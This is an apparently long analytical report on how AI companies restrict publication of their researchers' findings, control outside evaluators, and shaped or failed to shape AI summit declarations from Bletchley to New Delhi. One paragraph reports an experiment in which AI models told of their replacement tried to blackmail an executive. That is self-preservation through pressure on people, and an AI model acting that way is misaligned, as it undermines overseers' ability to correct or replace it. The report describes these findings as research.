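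Google's list of sensitive topics also included the oil industry, China, insurance, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google declined to comment to Reuters, but according to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Three employees told reporters Dave and Dastin that the policy had begun in June. A company can reasonably want its lawyers to know about a study of facial recognition, but because they step in before the research starts, a researcher might abandon the idea without leaving a draft.

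The clearest example of a change in wording was in a paper on systems that recommend content, like the one YouTube uses. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. According to the Reuters report, quoted in Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, the draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. Reuters found that the published version instead said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It also found that the published version did not credit the Google researchers.

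Another team had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After a long review, the authors removed passages on how this might break copyright and European privacy law, and Google let them publish the finding. This dilution is defensible, since computer scientists may be poor judges of European law, but it also removed the part most useful to someone who wanted to sue.

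Reuters had drafts and internal messages, so its evidence of what Google did and what changed is better than any available for most standards committees. But Google published hundreds of AI papers a year, and three cases can't show how often it made such requests.

### Tighter rules since 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former research scientists. Fortune (2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

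One employee told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had blocked research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. If the employee was right, DeepMind withheld safety information about both its own model and a competitor's, apparently for business reasons.

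The embargo looks more like ordinary competition than an attempt to hide risks. A method that improves Gemini is worth more if OpenAI learns of it six months later. The trend extends beyond one company. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* notes that AI companies now withhold research they might once have shared. Safety research can still suffer if it depends on the technical details being withheld.

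Secrecy can also drive staff away. Zeki, a firm that studies the movement of AI talent, told Fortune that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded employees. But of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those companies also restrict publication, so pay, influence or the work itself may have mattered more.

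Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what economic research he could publish. He wrote to colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team left. The complaint was that OpenAI played down evidence of AI's economic harms, which would matter to legislators considering AI's effects on jobs.

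Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by telling staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. This is a reasonable aim for a business, but it would give OpenAI grounds to hold back a study of job losses until it had something to offer the people affected. Nobody has published the disputed studies, so outsiders can't judge whether they were sound.

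Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, gave a more measured account when he left in October 2024. He said the company's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him. His testimony is useful because he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's.

### Contracts that outlast the job

A company can restrict what researchers say even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and the terms became public.

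In November 2026 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to remove similar clauses. Some London staff's contracts forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which draws on a *Washington Post* report. Google answered that it does not enforce the clauses against former employees, has changed the terms for new ones, and has always encouraged open discussion of safety. It had not changed the existing contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee as saying, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." An unenforced clause can still deter someone who can't afford to test it in court.

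Whistleblower laws in California, the EU and Britain protect some disclosures, but none gives a scientist the right to publish a paper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large developers who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. A researcher who finds that her employer's software discriminates would rarely meet that test. EU whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, which could include failures to address bias once the relevant duties apply. British law voids contract terms that stop workers from making legally protected disclosures, but sets stricter conditions for going to the press than to a regulator.

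In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that deals with governments. Critics feared the team would lose independence and access to DeepMind's work. The move gives people with a policy agenda more authority over the team, but there is no public evidence so far that they have stopped a paper.

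Companies have also sought similar control over what outsiders publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to a rival. A person familiar with earlier reviews said that information a company considers secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk.

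Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish until at least 5 October, according to two people cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. That last rule is good because readers at least learn that something is missing. Anthropic also pays its first embedded evaluator, a firm owned by Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

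### Damaging findings that companies published

Companies do publish unwelcome results about their own products. In May 2021 Twitter reported that its software for cropping photos favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. The results confirmed a bias that users had been complaining about for months. Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically. The team that did the study lost most of its staff after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

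In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models learned that a fictional company planned to replace them. In one scenario, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of trials, and models from other developers also attempted blackmail. The same year, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

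These publications are strong evidence that companies don't suppress everything damaging, but weaker evidence that they publish without regard to their interests. Anthropic's reputation rests partly on its safety research, and its experiment also embarrassed competitors. OpenAI released its figures while announcing that it had made ChatGPT respond better in such conversations. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* warns that companies can publish the remedies that worked and leave out those that failed, which gives an impression of steady progress.

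The published cases cover both bias and loss of control, so companies don't seem to ban either subject. But they may be more willing to publish research on a fault they can fix, or one their rivals share, than on a fault that would force them to withdraw a profitable product. Testing that would again require a list of the studies they decided not to publish.

### Studies that never start

A company can also prevent a study without censoring any paper. An outsider who wants to know whether hiring software meets the 80% limit needs to know who applied and whom the software shortlisted. If the vendor refuses to share that data, the outsider has no study to submit. The vendor may have a good reason to refuse, since applicants didn't agree to let strangers study their careers.

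*The Risks of Industry Influence*, by the biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, describes how this happened with social media. Platforms gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s, then cut access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' details. Privacy was a real concern, but the restrictions also protected the companies from scrutiny. X later told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used data gathered from the site to report a rise in hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024.

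Access on a company's terms can also weaken a study. Academics in one data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for data, then found after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users with known political leanings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate. In a joint project on the 2020 US election, every experiment needed Meta's approval, and the independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and its academic partners didn't disclose them when they published.

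The same project shows how a statistical threshold can change a conclusion. People who stopped using Facebook before the election were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The chance of seeing a difference at least that large if stopping had no effect was 1.5%, below the usual 5% limit. After the team corrected for testing many outcomes at once, the figure rose to 7.6%, so they did not count the difference as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta researchers had accepted a 10% limit when reporting that Facebook benefited users' well-being. The comparison is a little unfair, because that study dates from 2010, before standards tightened, and the later correction was sound practice, but it still shows why outsiders need to be able to reanalyse the data.

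Companies can also avoid collecting evidence. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather data on children using its virtual reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any deletions protected children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude from this and other leaks that technology companies routinely find harms and hide them. The leaks are good evidence that some companies have done this. But nobody knows how common it is, because employees have little reason to leak a study that passed review without trouble.

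### Would the proposed safeguards help?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would let companies and universities keep working together, but would require an independent ethics board to approve company experiments on people before a journal could publish them. They might also require companies to register each study in advance. Like audits, registration would show how many studies went unpublished. However, they acknowledge that a company could analyse its data privately first and register only the studies whose results it liked.

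Registration would also miss much AI research. An ethics board might never see a test of hiring software on old applications, because many boards exempt studies that use existing data. The parrots paper contained no experiment to register. For papers like that, companies would have to report how many they had refused and why, and none of the proposals includes this.

Another proposal would make companies release internal research after a fixed period. This addresses buried findings most directly, but it could lead a company to stop asking risky questions, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised it to do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest a milder version in which companies disclose which experiments they ran but not the results. That would be easier to accept and would still show what a company had investigated, but it would reveal little about a company that chose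 not to investigate.

Access to data would help more, because outsiders could then do the studies themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data on certain risks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose secure facilities where researchers can analyse sensitive data without copying it, and independent boards to decide who gets in. A similar arrangement for hiring software could protect applicants' privacy and let a university calculate selection ratios. The vendor could no longer prevent the study by withholding the data, or use its internal review to change or block the paper.

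## What governments and companies agreed at AI summits

While AI companies were restricting what their researchers could publish, they were also promising governments that they would test their most advanced models and disclose the dangers. They made the boldest of these promises in Seoul in May 2024, at the second of four AI summits. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the last two were in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series began, according to TIME, as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety".

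### What the four texts contain

None of the summit declarations creates a binding duty. Before the Paris summit, officials asked the EU's member states to approve the statement as a non-binding instrument (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

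| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What companies signed | Catastrophic risk | Bias and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Ten joined a statement on testing models with governments | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Human rights, fairness and "bias mitigation" need attention |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | 16, later 20, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 27 countries agree separately to work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Support for human rights in the declaration, but no measure on discrimination in the companies' commitments |
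| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or Britain | No new joint safety pledge | A reference to the earlier voluntary commitments | Human rights and gender equality, with no specific duty |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US and China | 13 promised to publish data on AI use and test models in more languages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

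Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to "AI safety" in the summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the research centre Carnegie India. It shows how far the emphasis moved, but not whether the declarations required anyone to act.

### The promise to stop

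Governments agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and control dangerous capabilities, but did not ask them to stop development at any point. The next day, ten companies and eleven governments, counting the EU, issued a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those governments.

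The idea of a threshold came partly from the companies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several began publishing protocols for evaluating and responding to severe risks in September 2023. At the Seoul summit, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu signed a shared commitment to this practice.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold.

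Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model would give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has reached that point, the company has to add safeguards and abandon the model if they don't work well enough. But the company chooses the threshold, with input from its government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the model has crossed it. It can also revise its approach if it publishes its reasons. A company with a valuable but dangerous model could therefore raise the threshold without clearly breaking its promise.

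Ministers from 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop common thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, sets no thresholds. It notes the companies' earlier commitments without adding to them, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention those commitments.

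By July 2026 some companies had weakened the promise themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a review for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The companies' best defence is competitive pressure, which they also cite when they ask for common rules. Shared thresholds would have reduced that pressure, so governments helped to undermine the promise by not delivering them.

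The commitment to publish a framework fared better than the commitment to stop, a decision companies still control. California's SB 53 made publication a legal duty for large developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

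### Did the companies keep their Seoul commitments?

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to do so nine months after the deadline.

The most detailed recent assessment of the other twelve is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. A framework that half meets a criterion earns half of that criterion's weight.

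Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with little experience of risk management. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted every leading practice already in use at one or more of the twelve companies. So inexperience can't fully explain the gap, though a small developer might not be able to afford all of those practices.

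The study grades the content of the frameworks, not the companies' behaviour, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework or score badly while acting cautiously. The criteria are also stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company kept 18% of its promises. An earlier check by the campaign group The Midas Project, which followed the Seoul text more closely, was similarly critical. It found that most of the original 16 companies had not met every component by February 2025, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

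Companies did better on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, and the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum all received at least 66%. The first companies to sign generally scored higher than later ones, probably because the commitments matched what they already did. A company may therefore keep a pledge without having changed its behaviour because of it.

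### What happened to discrimination and rights

At Bletchley, governments mentioned employment among the areas where AI already poses significant risks. They agreed that fairness and bias needed to be addressed, but did not say who should do it or how. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is similarly general about human rights. In their own Seoul commitments, companies promised only to prioritise research on "societal risks", so a signatory could keep every commitment without checking whether its model shortlists fewer women than men for jobs.

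The Paris statement gave more space to rights, inclusion and sustainability, but its wording was still too general to test a product against. The New Delhi declaration omitted human rights and bias. The closest remaining measure is the companies' promise to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. This could help people whom AI serves badly, and it is more concrete than anything on bias at the earlier summits. But hiring software that reads Hindi applications perfectly could still select women at two-thirds the rate of men.

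Catastrophic risk and discrimination therefore both disappeared from the main text. The Seoul commitments fit the suspicion that companies would rather discuss distant dangers than present ones, since the commitments included a detailed plan for distant dangers and almost none for present ones. New Delhi doesn't fit that suspicion, because neither subject displaced the other.

### Did companies change the emphasis?

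Companies had access to the organisers. About 40 companies and industry groups were on the Bletchley guest list, and company chief executives shared a stage with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi. Investment gave host governments a reason to please the companies. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France around the time of the Paris summit, and Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements linked to the New Delhi summit at over $200 billion. Axios (2026) reports that Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Indian government agencies on science and education, and that Nvidia said it was working with local providers to expand India's AI infrastructure.

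The New Delhi pledges also suited the companies. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Better performance in Indian languages would help them sell to Indian customers. The pledges could not force a company to withhold a model.

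However, companies probably didn't change the declarations at the last two summits, because the texts were almost final before the summits began. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials had the Paris text ready for adoption three days before the summit opened. A draft of the New Delhi text in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated six days before that summit began, is nearly identical to the final version and already omits safety, bias and human rights. Companies could have lobbied earlier. The draft is "revised", according to its cover note, so previous versions might show who requested which changes.

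One change probably happened during that earlier drafting. According to Singh and colleagues, a working group in New Delhi proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI systems. The declaration contains a "Trusted AI Commons" with a similar purpose. If they are the same project, somebody replaced "Safety" with "Trusted" but kept the resources, which looks more like a diplomatic compromise than an attempt to save companies money.

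The companies' pledges also suggest that host governments shape what is agreed more than the companies do. In Seoul, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta signed a promise to stop dangerous development because Britain and South Korea asked for one, and the same four signed pledges about usage data and languages when India asked for those. Not all of them welcomed the change of subject. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it paid too little attention to the risks of rapidly advancing AI.

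Sponsorship and side events are harder to assess. The FAccT conference published accounts showing what each company paid, but the summit organisers do not appear to have done so. For sponsorship, side events and the investment announcements, the record shows only that companies were present and had something to gain. Nobody has published a company's request to remove safety or rights from a summit declaration.

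### What governments wanted

Governments had their own reasons to change the emphasis, many of which they stated openly. India wanted to show that a developing country could set the agenda. Most countries don't build the most advanced models, so they gain little directly from a threshold for halting development of those models and much more from cheap access to computing power, data and software. The New Delhi declaration gives most of its space to access, skills, science and economic growth. It also covers far more developing countries than the ten-country Seoul declaration, which neither India nor Brazil endorsed.

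The United States objected to regulation. Vice-President JD Vance argued in Paris that excessive European rules could hold back innovation, and the US refused to sign the summit's statement. In New Delhi, the Oman Observer reported, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The US nevertheless signed that summit's non-binding declaration. It also signed a bilateral declaration with India in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), US officials were promoting exports of American chips, cloud services and models, partly as a way for other countries to build their own capabilities.

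Rivalry with China gives the US another reason to avoid limiting its own developers. But China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, so its government was willing to sign texts that mention safety.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. It then signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained even less on both. Unless Britain's priorities changed in the year between the two summits, its stated objection can't fully explain its choices.

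Governments' own aims explain the changes to the declarations better than company pressure does, especially the changes to wording on rights. A company loses almost nothing when governments endorse human rights in a voluntary text, so it has little reason to spend money or goodwill on getting the phrase removed. A government may care more, because it dislikes outside criticism of its record or needs signatures from other governments that do. India delayed releasing the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to the *Oman Observer*, and vague wording makes signatures easier to collect.

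The two explanations can overlap, since companies also lobby their own governments. If American developers persuaded the US government to oppose international rules, they could have influenced the New Delhi text without speaking to an Indian official. Meta's and Nvidia's reported opposition to an American standards body in 2026 makes this plausible. To show that it happened at the summits, an investigator would need the American negotiating instructions and records of the meetings that preceded those instructions.

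### Who was left out?

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called it a "closed door event" in an open letter to the prime minister. They said it concentrated on remote existential risks and marginalised the workers and communities AI already affected. The British government replied that it had consulted widely. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand, and the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "broad and inclusive discussion".

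The guest list partly supports the government's position. It included about as many companies and industry groups as academic and civil society organisations, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But the statement on testing lists only governments and companies as participants, so critics had a better chance of joining the general discussion than of taking part in the most practical agreement. The letter's complaint about priorities was also fair, because the declaration acknowledged bias but its agenda for further work concerned the risks of the most advanced models.

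Later summits were far larger. Participants from over 100 countries, including members of civil society, attended in Paris. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 in-person attendees in New Delhi, with delegations from more than 100 countries and over 300 exhibitors. High attendance weakens the complaint that the summits are closed more than it weakens the complaint about influence, since visitors to an exhibition don't negotiate a declaration. A country can also endorse a declaration while sending few people. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, yet China endorsed the text.

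JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that rights groups criticised the New Delhi summit for its lack of binding safeguards. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that other critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public. The organisers could answer that no summit in the series had produced binding safeguards, and that the 90 countries backing the declaration include those that earlier meetings left out. That defends the wide participation, but it doesn't explain why a non-binding text could not mention rights.

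### Meetings since New Delhi

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is separate from the summit series, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the dialogue drew several thousand people from over 170 countries. Speaking for about 40 governments, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked for AI governance "firmly anchored" in human rights and for processes that genuinely include groups outside government.

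Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, but it mentions no agreed threshold or rule on discrimination. A panel of 40 independent experts presented an assessment of AI's opportunities and risks. One of them, Song Haitao, said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards (王 and 陈, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026). On his account, one request can include both wider access and better safety. The next UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

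The fifth summit in the original series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and, unlike the New Delhi declaration, includes "safe use" among its priorities. Companies, researchers and civil society can join consultations beforehand. Stakeholders surveyed for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) were frustrated with summits that produce principles without implementation and wanted Geneva to go beyond declarations. The association digitalswitzerland plans a large side event to connect Swiss members with international organisations and companies, but this will not give those members a vote on the text. Switzerland does not appear to have published a draft declaration yet.
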